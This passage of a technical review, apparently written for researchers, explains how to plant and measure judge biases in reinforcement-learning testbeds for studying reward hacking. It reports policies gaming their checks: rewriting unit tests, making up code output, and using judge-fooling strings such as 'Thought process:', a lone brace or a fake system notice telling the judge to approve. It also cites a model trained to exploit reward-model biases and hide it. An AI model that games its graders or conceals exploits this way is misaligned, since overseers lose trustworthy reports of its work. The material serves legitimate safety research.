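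The second condition could shift the onset even if the researchers rescaled the first. An answer counts as high-scoring if its proxy reward is at least 0.99. At α = 1.0 the bonus alone is enough. At 0.5 an answer with the feature also needs a clean reward of 0.49, and at 0.3 it needs 0.69. A larger bonus therefore puts more answers with the feature in the high-scoring set, even if the policy doesn't change. This would explain an earlier onset if the cutoff stayed at 0.99, but the paper also doesn't state whether it did.

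The difference may not need an explanation. Depending on the thresholds, onset in the format runs ranged from step 301 to 443 at α = 0.5, and from step 262 to beyond 360 at α = 1.0. These ranges overlap so much that the sweep gives no good evidence that a larger format bonus leads to faster hacking.

It remains odd that tripling the bonus had no effect on prevalence. Wang and colleagues attribute the format's slow spread to its difficulty for a small model, but that doesn't explain why the spread was equally slow at every bonus size. Perhaps something other than the bonus raised prevalence to that level, such as a clean reward that already favoured orderly sections. Counting the format in a run trained on the clean reward alone would test this.

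### Too weak or too strong

If a bias is too weak, the policy may not exploit it before the run ends. The experimenter then can't tell whether the bias was too small, the feature too rare or the run too short. If the effect does appear, it may build up too slowly for the experimenter to tell when it began, as it did in the sycophancy runs by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

A weak bias is also hard to separate from error in the clean reward. In CHERRL, two authors scored answers by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. A change in the clean reward about as large as a 0.1 bonus could therefore reflect the judge's errors instead of a change in quality.

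A bias that is too strong weakens the training signal for quality. In the eight-answer example, the difference in advantage between the best and worst answers falls from 3.06 without a bonus to 1.06 at α = 1.0. The policy still gets some reward for quality, but much less than for the feature. At that size the bonus equals the full range of the quality scale, so a worthless answer with the feature ties with a perfect answer without it. Such a reward may no longer be a reasonable proxy, and *Correlated Proxies* counts a failure as reward hacking only if the proxy was reasonable to begin with.

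Ichihara and colleagues give an example of swamping in translation. They rewarded policies for accurate and readable Japanese, and the readability scores varied more from answer to answer. A small Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually answered in simple English instead of Japanese. An outside judge preferred its translations to those of the untrained model only 35.6% of the time.

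In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse when they added a brevity reward to a correctness reward. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, a small model replied "1" in an eight-token boxed template. The right answer is 4, which a policy trained on correctness alone had worked out in 205 tokens. The model could earn the brevity reward every time with a short reply, but it could earn the correctness reward only by getting the answer right.

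A judge can probably give a larger bonus for a stock closing line than for brevity before quality collapses, because a closing line can be added to any answer, while brevity leaves less room to work the answer out. But a large bonus can also start the hacking too early. Wang and colleagues used the first 60 steps of their main runs as a record of behaviour before hacking. In the HealthBench run at α = 1.0, hacking began at step 70, only ten steps after that record ended. An even stronger bias could leave no clean period at all.

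By this arithmetic, a bonus of two to four times the within-group standard deviation is a sensible first choice. When one answer in eight shows the feature, a bonus of this size gives about 60% to 80% of the maximum push and leaves a clear difference between good and bad answers. Experimenters should measure the standard deviation again whenever they change the policy. Li and colleagues found that a weight that was safe for one model size failed at another, and that lowering the weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

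## Whether the bias holds across prompts and judges

A judge that adds 0.2 to every answer with the target feature has the same mean shift as one that adds 0.8 to a quarter of them and nothing to the rest. Whether a policy can exploit the bias depends partly on what causes the variation. There are four possible sources:

- Repeated calls: the judge scores the same text differently when it reads it again.
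- Prompts: the judge rewards the feature in answers to some questions but not others.
- Instructions: a differently worded judge prompt makes the bias larger or smaller.
- Judge models: another judge, or a newer version of the same one, doesn't share the bias.

The policy can learn how the bias varies between prompts, because it sees the prompt, but it can't learn to predict the random variation between repeated calls to the judge. Variation between judge instructions and between judges matters when someone changes the instructions or replaces the judge.

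### Why policies learn systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) call a checker's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the question or answer, such as a keyword. They trained two small models on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a variant of GRPO and a checker with planted errors. The table shows the percentage of new sums each model got right after 500 steps.

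| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by about 3 points. Accepting every answer that contained the word "python" lowered it by 85 points, although few answers contained that word at the start of training. The model learned to write some code and then make up the code's output.

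Random errors each reward something different, so their effects largely cancel over many prompts. A systematic error rewards the same property every time, and its effects add up. It can also teach a model to avoid something. When the checker rejected a formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and then learned the task almost as well as with a perfect checker.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, give the arithmetic for random errors. If a checker wrongly accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, a right answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is:

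J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If the checker accepts half of all wrong answers and makes no other mistakes, J is 0.5. Correct answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so training moves in the right direction, but with a weaker signal.

A weaker reward signal usually slows learning, but not always. A run of fixed length may end before the policy catches up, which could explain OLMo's 80.0 in the table. Gupta and Joshi also report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in one case when the rewards were reversed for 30% of questions, even though J was still 0.4.

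Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested a form of random error that GRPO tolerates well. Their policy, Qwen3 8B, wrote short Python programs, and the reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed. With probability p, the researchers reversed every test result for a whole group of answers. This turns each advantage A into −A, so the average advantage is:

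(1 − p)·A + p·(−A) = (1 − 2p)·A

At p = 0.2, the training signal pushes the policy in the usual direction with 60% of the usual strength. The trained policy's average score was within 1 percentage point of the 0.890 reached with correct rewards, although the confidence interval includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. The loss was about 2 points at p = 0.3 and substantial at p = 0.4 and above.

Reversing the results of individual answers seems to do more harm than reversing those of whole groups, because it changes which answers in a group come out ahead. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 for individual answers, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without errors. The 0.864 figure comes from only two runs.

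These errors were resampled each time the policy was given a problem, so they don't show what happens when a judge keeps making the same mistake. Plesner and colleagues also trained the policy with language models as judges, which predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.704, and the score later fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. The policy seems to have exploited systematic errors in the smaller judge, but there was only one run per judge and the researchers didn't identify an exploit.

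If a planted bias is systematic, it can therefore survive a fair amount of random noise in the judge, though the run may need to be longer.

### Repeated calls and different prompts

Recent judges are not always more repeatable than old ones. When Lukassen and colleagues sent open-ended prompts twice, the five LLM judges from 2026 repeated between 90.7% and 98.2% of their verdicts, while GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated 95.9%. On questions with a definite answer, the 2026 judges repeated at least 97.4%, so a judge's noise level depends on what it is judging.

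A repeatable judge can still be heavily biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with test–retest reliability of at least 0.95 and a strong preference for one position in the pair. They present this as a warning to people who use judges for evaluation. An experimenter planting a flaw wants this combination of high repeatability and strong bias, though not a bias towards position, which the policy can't control.

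Differences between prompts are larger. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the prompt accounted for about 40% of the variation in whether a cue changed a verdict. For emotional tone, it accounted for 90% among LLM judges. Some emotional rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. The rewrites may have altered more than the tone, for instance by making some answers less clear, and only human ratings could settle that.

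Low-confidence verdicts are the easiest to change. In most of the tests, cues changed 30% of the verdicts that decision models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and invented citations, which changed even confident verdicts. A bias that looks strong on evenly matched answers may therefore have little effect when one answer is clearly better.

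An average over prompts can hide a bias that changes direction from prompt to prompt. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 for a closing joke on 60% of prompts and deducts 0.5 on the other 40%. The mean shift is 0.1. A policy that always jokes gains 0.1 per answer on average, but one that learns to joke only where the judge rewards it gains 0.3. Jokes would then level off at 60% of answers, which an experimenter could easily mistake for slow or incomplete hacking. Reporting the share of prompts with a positive shift alongside the mean would reveal the problem.

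### Rewording the judge's instructions

Small additions to a judge's prompt can change its verdicts considerably. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked judges to choose the better of two pieces of code, and added prompt cues that favoured the answer in one position, such as appeals to authority and irrelevant distractions. Several cues pushed judges towards the favoured position across code generation, code repair and test generation. Accuracy rose when the better answer was in that position and fell when it wasn't. In the largest change for a GPT-based judge, a distraction cut accuracy on test generation from 77.46% to 62.51%.

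Averaging accuracy over both positions could hide the effect, because the gains and losses would partly cancel. The right measure is how often the judge moves towards the favoured answer.

Rewording can also stop a judge from answering in the required format. One general-purpose Qwen judge in the same study gave a correctly formatted verdict on only about 44% of inputs. In training, every missing verdict would need a default score, and if the judge fails more often on certain kinds of answer, that default introduces another bias.

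There is less evidence on whether a bias stays the same size when the instructions change but their meaning doesn't. Lukassen and colleagues arranged the same text in three formats for decision models. Changing the format altered about 5% of verdicts, but a model's average excess (the share of verdicts a cue changes beyond chance) differed by at most 4.1 points across formats. They did not repeat this for judges that write text.

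*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) cites JudgeSense, a benchmark that gives judges differently worded prompts with the same meaning. In the benchmark's pairwise tasks, eight of nine judges always picked the first answer. Such a judge is perfectly consistent across wordings, but its verdicts don't depend on what the answers contain.

The safe course is to measure the bias with the exact prompt the judge will use to assign rewards and to keep that prompt unchanged for the whole experiment.

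### Different judges and newer models

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether judges prefer long answers. Norman and colleagues found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 of their judges. Soumik tested five of the same judges and found that three preferred longer answers, one was close to neutral and one leaned towards shorter ones.

| Judge | Verbosity in Norman and colleagues | Verbosity in Soumik | Preference for formatted text in Soumik |
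|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The two verbosity columns measure different things. Norman and colleagues took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, and correlated the difference in length with the verdict. The paired answers also differ in quality, which determines many of the verdicts. A judge that favors length only when two answers are otherwise equal could therefore show almost no correlation, as could one that favors longer answers on some prompts and shorter ones on others.

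Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. A fair judge would call each pair a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. This test is closer to what a planted flaw requires, because the content stays roughly the same while the length changes.

With 50 pairs, though, a score of −0.12 means Claude chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one. The standard error could be as large as 0.14, so the evidence that Claude prefers brevity is weak. Llama chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one, which is hard to attribute to chance.

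The last column comes from pairs with the same content in formatted and plain text. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version, but GPT-4o had hardly any preference for it. An experimenter who chose formatting as the target feature based on the other four judges would have found little of that bias in GPT-4o.

Biases also change between model generations. Lukassen and colleagues ran tests from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases, on two judges from the original 2024 study and five from 2026. Swapping the order of two answers changed 37% and 21% of the older judges' verdicts beyond chance, but at most 6% for any newer judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but the 2026 judges penalized them, so a policy trained to exploit padding with GPT-3.5 Turbo would lose reward under any of the newer judges. Reactions to emotional tone and citations had not weakened.

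Judges that share a base model don't necessarily share a bias. A claim that most people preferred one answer changed 6% of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26% and 27% for two decision models built on it.

Judges do share some weaknesses. Cues changed the verdicts of the 2026 LLM judges and the decision models on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the prompt effects. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes because their errors overlapped. Finding a bias in several judges is therefore weaker evidence that the next judge will have it than it would be if their errors were independent.

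Some differences between judges reflect ability instead of preference. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, reserve "bias" for the effect of features irrelevant to the task. Under this definition, a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error rather than shown a bias. They therefore measure bias only on pairs that the judge got right before they added the irrelevant feature. The distinction helps to explain a judge's behaviour, but a policy can exploit either kind of failure if it can reproduce the trigger.

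### Testing the exact string

A label like "reasoning openers" or "empty symbols" can cover strings that a judge treats very differently. Lyu and colleagues sorted answers that fool mathematical judges into 14 families and measured how often each judge accepted particular strings as correct on 471 problems. A single string's acceptance rate differed from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points.

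Rates for the same string also vary from judge to judge:

| Judge | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | At most 0.4% | At most 0.4% |

The second judge in the table is a version of the third with further training in checking answers. It is more accurate than the third on ordinary answers but accepts a lone brace almost five times as often.

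GRPO reinforces the strings that the policy actually writes, so Lyu and colleagues based their predictions on individual strings rather than family averages. Similar rules can also have different effects. "Certainly" and "python" are both single words that earned an undeserved reward, but one left the arithmetic models with a good part of their gains and the other destroyed their performance. In CHERRL, features under one label also differed between datasets. A policy may drift from the planted string to a near variant, so a few dozen variants are worth testing too.

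### When a detector awards the bonus

With a reward bonus, consistency depends on the detector, whose mistakes reduce the average gain from adding the feature. If the bonus α is 0.5 and the detector flags 80% of answers that have the feature (hits) and 10% of those that don't (false alarms), adding the feature raises the reward by 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.35 on average. The difference between the two rates, 0.70, is the detector's J.

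These averages may conceal differences between prompts, as in this invented example:

| Prompts | Hits | False alarms | Value of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 95% | 5% | 0.45 |
| Formatting instructions | 65% | 15% | 0.25 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 80% | 10% | 0.35 |

The feature is worth nearly twice as much on medical questions. If hacking appeared on those questions first, the experimenter might attribute the timing to something about medicine when the detector caused it.

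False alarms lower the feature's average value and also spread out the scores within a group. In the group of eight answers used earlier, the clean scores had a standard deviation of 0.131, so a perfectly detected bonus of 0.5 was worth 3.8 standard deviations. Random false alarms at a rate of 10% add variation with a standard deviation of 0.15, which raises the total standard deviation to about 0.20. The feature's average value of 0.35 is then worth only 1.8 standard deviations.

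Raising α to 0.71 brings the average value back to 0.5, but this is still only 2.0 standard deviations, because the bonuses given to false alarms grow too. No bonus size could take it past 2.3. While the feature is rare, a detector that catches only 60% of cases but never gives a false alarm would reach 2.3 standard deviations with α = 0.5, better than the original detector. If 1% of answers have the feature, a detector with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate gives about 93% of its bonuses to answers without it.

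All this assumes that the detector's mistakes are random. If it regularly mistakes "I hope this helps" for a blessing, the experimenter has accidentally planted a second flaw, and the policy may exploit it instead. Egashira and colleagues saw something similar when they used a language-identification program to withhold the reward from answers in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept answering in English but inserted repetitive words that made the program misidentify the language.

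Missed detections can also prevent hacking. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, the models no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% they didn't exploit the word. In that design a right answer earns the full reward without the trick, so the trick is an alternative to solving the problem. Once a policy solves more than half the problems, a trick that works half the time earns less than trying to solve them. A CHERRL bonus is added to the rubric score, so good answers gain from it too, and missed detections should only slow the hacking.

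Experimenters can estimate both rates by labelling a sample of the policy's answers by hand. With 200 answers that have the feature and 200 that don't, the value of 0.35 in the example would have a standard error of about 0.02. The sample should cover each type of prompt and include answers from late in training, when the policy may have learned wordings that the detector misclassifies.

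## Whether the policy will find the bias

Training reinforces only what the policy writes, so Gupta and Joshi call a flaw exploitable only if the policy can produce the flaw's trigger often enough.

Lyu and colleagues have made the fullest study of how often a policy must produce an exploit to learn it. At the rate their untrained policy answered with a lone brace or a similar trick, it would do so about eight times in a training run of 76,800 answers, too few to learn from even if the judge accepted them all.

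### Exposure

Two rates determine how many rewards a trick earns at the start of training. Propensity is the share of the policy's answers that use the trick, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts a wrong answer of that kind. Their product is the exposure. Multiplying it by the number of answers per step gives the expected number of rewards:

rewarded exploits per step = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

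Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step and the judge accepts a trick 60% of the time. If the policy tries the trick in 1% of its answers, the trick is rewarded about 1.5 times per step, compared with about 6.1 times if the policy tries it in 4%.

Researchers can measure both the propensity and the false-positive rate before training. Lyu and colleagues estimated propensity from 4,000 answers, about 5% of the number in one run. If a trick appears in none of the 4,000, its propensity is below 0.075% with 95% confidence. At that propensity, there would be at most 0.19 rewarded exploits per step, however lenient the judge is. With a reward bonus, the detector's hit rate replaces the false-positive rate.

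### Fourteen tricks at three doses

To test whether exposure predicts hacking, the researchers first had to make the tricks more common. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with tricks, and fine-tuned the policy (trained it to imitate these examples). They used one trick from each of their 14 families, including a fake system notice with instructions for the judge to approve the answer.

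They divided the tricks at random into three groups and made three versions of the policy. In each version, each trick in one group made up 0.3% of the examples, each trick in another 1.2%, and each trick in the last 4.0%. The groups swapped percentages between versions, so each trick had each percentage once, regardless of how often the judges accepted it.

The policies then trained for 300 GRPO steps with a judge's verdict as the only reward. There were 36 main runs:

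- 24 core runs combined four judges, hard or easy maths problems, and the three versions of the policy.
- 9 runs paired three further judges with the hard problems, to see whether the findings held for new judges.
- 3 control runs started from a policy fine-tuned without any tricks.

Every 10 steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. An answer counted as an exploit if it used a trick and was wrong, but the judge still approved it. A trick had an event if the share of answers that exploited it was at least 5 percentage points (10 of the 200 answers) above its starting level at two consecutive evaluations. The onset was the first of those two evaluations.

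The policy exploited at least one trick in twelve runs. For each measure calculated before training, the table shows how often the highest-scoring trick was the one the policy exploited first.

| Measure | Correct in 12 runs |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 |
| Propensity alone | 2 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first trick the policy exploited had the highest product of propensity and false-positive rate, but not the highest value of either one alone.

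Exposure has a smaller lead over the false-positive rate in predicting whether the policy exploits a trick at all. In the core runs, a randomly chosen exploited trick had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time. Much of this task is easy because a trick that the judge never accepts scores zero on both measures. An audit of the judge alone can therefore rule out most harmless flaws, but it is a poor guide to which of the remaining ones the policy will exploit.

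The 12 successes are also less independent than they look, because those runs started from only three fine-tuned policies.

Whether a higher dose causes more exploitation is a little less certain. Each core run tested 14 tricks, giving 112 combinations of run and trick at each dose. The policy exploited none of them at 0.3%, 2 at 1.2% and 7 at 4.0%. This trend narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), partly because all nine cases involved the same four tricks. All three seeded runs matched to the controls had an event, while none of the controls did.

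### From rewards to onset

In the main runs, no trick that started below 1.92 rewarded exploits per step (an exposure of 0.75%) had an event. Of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems, 13 had at least one trick above that level, and 12 of those 13 had an event. The other eight runs had no events, but three of them used a judge that accepts almost no tricks, so they provide little evidence about where the threshold lies.

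1.92 is just the lowest value at which exploitation occurred in the core runs, but it correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with new judges.

In the example with 60% acceptance, a propensity of 1% gives 1.5 rewarded exploits per step, below this level, while 4% gives 6.1, well above it. The tricks that had events collected between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand, which would take roughly 40 to 130 steps at a constant 6.1 per step.

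The rate doesn't stay constant, because training makes a rewarded trick more common. The first exploited tricks collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their starting rate. The researchers fitted a curve to the 12 onsets, which works out as:

onset step ≈ 281 / (rewarded exploits per step at the start)^1.03

At 6.1 rewarded exploits per step, the curve predicts onset at about step 43, with a 90% range of roughly 23 to 81. Doubling that rate roughly halves the time to onset.

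These counts may not carry over to other batch sizes. The loss in these runs averages over all the text in a step, so doubling the number of answers would double the rewarded exploits but halve the weight of each. The exposure of 0.75% is probably a safer guide than the count of 1.92.

Tricks made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, which is not a very natural starting point. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned six more policies with only two tricks each, and the two tricks together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which exposure favoured one trick while either propensity or the false-positive rate favoured the other, and they recorded their predictions before training. The table shows the first of two runs for each pair, with propensity and false-positive rate in brackets.

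| Trick with higher exposure | Other trick | Rewarded exploits per step | Predicted onset | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority (2.1%, 61%) | Claim of a proof (0.6%, 90%) | 3.3 and 1.4 | 82 | 60 |
| Lone brace (2.5%, 69%) | "Thought process:" (0.7%, 86%) | 4.3 and 1.5 | 62 | 40 |
| Claim of a proof (1.4%, 90%) | Fake system notice (1.9%, 30%) | 3.2 and 1.4 | 84 | 60 |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the trick with the higher exposure. Every onset fell within the predicted 90% range but came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. Perhaps the tricks spread faster because each competed with one other trick instead of 13.

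The researchers trained a policy only if its leading trick had at least 2.5 rewarded exploits per step and at least 1.3 times as many as the runner-up, so these runs don't test cases where the top two tricks have similar counts.

### Why only hard problems led to hacking

All the events in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, compared with five to seven times for easy problems. Twelve pairs of core runs differed only in difficulty. In seven of these, the trick spread on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some tricks failed to spread on easy problems even though they started at up to 9.4 rewarded exploits per step.

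The way GRPO calculates advantages offers an explanation. Each problem had a group of eight answers, and each answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, the mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). The advantage of an accepted answer is then:

advantage = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

Early in training, the judges vulnerable to these tricks accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

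The policy also loses reward when the judge rejects a trick. The table shows the effect for a trick that the judge accepts 60% of the time.

| | Hard problem (judge accepts 2 of 8) | Easy problem (judge accepts 5 of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage if the judge accepts the trick | +1.62 | +0.72 |
| Advantage if the judge rejects it | −0.54 | −1.21 |
| Average advantage of the trick | +0.76 | −0.05 |

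On average, training reinforces a trick only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the group's answers overall. On the easy problem, training slightly discourages the trick because an ordinary attempt is more likely to earn the reward. Raising the policy's propensity to use the trick would only make it learn to avoid the trick faster.

Lyu and colleagues multiplied propensity by this average advantage, and the product separated exploited from unexploited tricks 99.3% of the time in the core runs, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Most of the gain came from the easy problems. The hard and easy problems came from two collections in different proportions, which casts some doubt on the finding. The gap in acceptance rates remained within a single collection, but the researchers did not repeat the training on one collection alone.

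This reasoning doesn't apply to a bonus like the one in CHERRL. Good answers can get that bonus too, so the target feature increases the reward on easy prompts as well as hard ones.

### Competition from other flaws

A judge with a planted flaw still has its other flaws, and the policy may exploit one of those first. To test the effect of removing a flaw, Lyu and colleagues repeated four core runs with a rule that rejected one of the tricks. In two runs, they blocked the trick with the highest false-positive rate, which had not been the first to spread, and this did not change which trick spread first. In the other two, they blocked the trick that had spread first. Another trick took its place, and the first onset came only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

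Exposure predicted the winner in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate alone predicted it in none. In the fourth run, the fake system notice had the highest exposure and the actual winner ranked third. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of all the policy's answers, so the notice had almost no advantage and didn't spread.

Exposure predicts only which trick comes first. In three of the six runs with two tricks, the second trick's onset came 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first's, and the second had replaced the first by the end of the run. These second tricks had started at 0.89 to 1.46 rewarded exploits per step, below the level at which any trick in the main runs took off.

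They succeeded because the first trick had changed the comparison. When the lone brace fills most of a group, the group's acceptance rate approaches the brace's 69%. "Thought process:", which the judge accepts 86% of the time, then gets a positive advantage whenever it appears, but the policy has to produce it first. In one run, the second trick had the higher acceptance rate, but the policy had already stopped producing it and kept using the first.

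An experimenter should therefore work out the exposure of the judge's known flaws as well as that of the planted one. If the policy finds another flaw first, the run may contain plenty of hacking, but the experimenter may learn little about the planted flaw. Even if the policy finds the planted flaw first, the flaw's prevalence may fall later because the policy has found something that scores higher.

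### Why the starting rate is not enough

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with two known loopholes, using models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. A policy that hacked more before training sometimes reached onset later than one that hacked less, which is a reason for caution about predicting onset from starting rates.

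When hacking began also depended on the learning rate, the number of answers per problem and the order of the problems. More answers per problem made hacking start earlier, and moving from easy problems to hard ones made it worse. Deng and colleagues found orderings of the same problems that let training run almost twice as long before hacking took over.

Chance also had a large effect on onset. When the researchers used five runs to estimate the median onset of five more runs with identical settings, the estimate was off by about 24% on average. A single run in which the policy doesn't find the bias, like each of the two failures in CHERRL, is therefore weak evidence that it can't.

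These results don't contradict those of Lyu and colleagues, who mainly compared tricks within the same run, where the problems, learning rate and schedule are the same for every trick. Exposure is a good way to rank candidate flaws under one set of conditions, but is less reliable for predicting what happens when the conditions change.

A trick can also fade before the policy has been rewarded for it often enough to learn it. Egashira and colleagues repeated their keyword experiment with many three-token triggers, each of which guaranteed a reward. Rare triggers that usually appeared in wrong answers became even rarer, presumably because ordinary training discouraged those answers before the policy could learn to use the triggers. Rare triggers that usually appeared in right answers became more common as those answers did.

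The evidence for exposure is also limited because it comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on maths problems with whole-number answers. The researchers could count only the 14 kinds of trick they already knew, and a larger policy might find others. Nobody has yet shown that exposure predicts onset for something like a closing phrase in medical advice. Researchers could test this in CHERRL by comparing each feature's propensity with its onset.

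### Asking the policy for the feature

A quicker check is to ask the policy directly to produce the feature, as Wang and colleagues did with the CHERRL policy. The judge that awards the bonus decided whether each attempt succeeded. The table lists the results for all four features alongside when hacking began in training.

| Feature | Success when asked | Onset on VerInstruct | Onset on HealthBench |
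|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 100% | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Tone | 98.67% | None | Step 68 |
| Self-praise | 95% | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| Format | 66% | Step 301 | None |

A feature that the policy can't produce even on request will almost certainly fail as a planted flaw. A feature it can produce may still fail, as the tone bias did on VerInstruct. The policy could produce self-praise 95% of the time when asked, but it took more than 450 steps to exploit that bias on each dataset. Wang and colleagues instead link when exploitation starts to how often a feature accompanies good answers, which they measure with an odds ratio.

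Format was the only feature the policy often got wrong when asked. This fits the paper's view that the format spread slowly after onset because a small model has trouble with such a rigid structure.

That is plausible, but it is based on a single feature, and the numbers don't fit well. If a third of attempts fail, the average bonus for trying falls only from 0.5 to 0.33, yet after reaching 20% of answers, the format spread about 30 times more slowly than the lexical feature did on HealthBench. A low score on the request test is a reason to expect slow growth, but an experimenter can't use it to predict how slow.

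### Seeding the feature with examples

If a feature is too rare, the simplest fix is to choose a more common one. A closing phrase that the policy already uses in one of every 50 answers would appear about five times in a step of 256 answers. Experimenters who need a particular rare feature can teach it to the policy before training against the judge, though this makes the testbed somewhat less realistic.

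*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed how few examples this can take. Its models had to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Each model wrote its solution in one file and could also edit the file that tested the solution. For fine-tuning, the researchers collected about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the tests. About 1.2% had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did unprompted when it couldn't find a real solution.

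Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, two of the other six, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, went from almost no cheating to peaks of 80% to 90%. Two others cheated in fewer than 20% of their answers, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all. A dose that works on one policy can therefore fail on another.

In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. All three small models began cheating later at 5% than at the higher shares. The share of cheats seems to matter more than the number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated in under 20% of its answers with about 190 cheats among 15,600 examples, but its rate reached about 80% with 100 cheats among 2,000.

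A dose of around 1% is plausible, because developers often fine-tune small models on the answers of larger ones, and o4-mini cheated without being asked to. But the examples may teach a particular way of cheating as well as a willingness to cheat. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost entirely by rewriting the tests. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to one it could reach. The models also differ in size, so the examples may not be the only reason for the difference in method.

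Seeding suits studies of how an exploit spreads or whether a detector can flag it, but it is poorly suited to studying discovery because the experimenters supply the exploit. Any seeded study needs a control run with the same examples and a judge without the planted flaw, to show whether the feature would have spread or faded without the reward.

### Telling the policy about the judge

Experimenters can also describe the flaw to the policy instead of demonstrating it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) compares two ways of doing this with four models on coding tasks. In the first, the system prompt described three ways to cheat the tests, and all four models learned to cheat during training. Instructions not to cheat reduced and delayed the cheating but did not prevent it. In the second, the researchers first trained the models on synthetic documents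 about the testing environment and then used a system prompt that didn't mention cheating. All four models also cheated in this setup.

The second approach keeps the training prompt clean, but its effect is hard to predict. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking without giving examples of it. They report that such documents can increase or decrease hacking, though they call the work preliminary. Experimenters should therefore remeasure the model's propensity to hack after such training.

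In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They wanted the model to exploit such biases and hide that it was doing this, so that other researchers could practise uncovering the behaviour.

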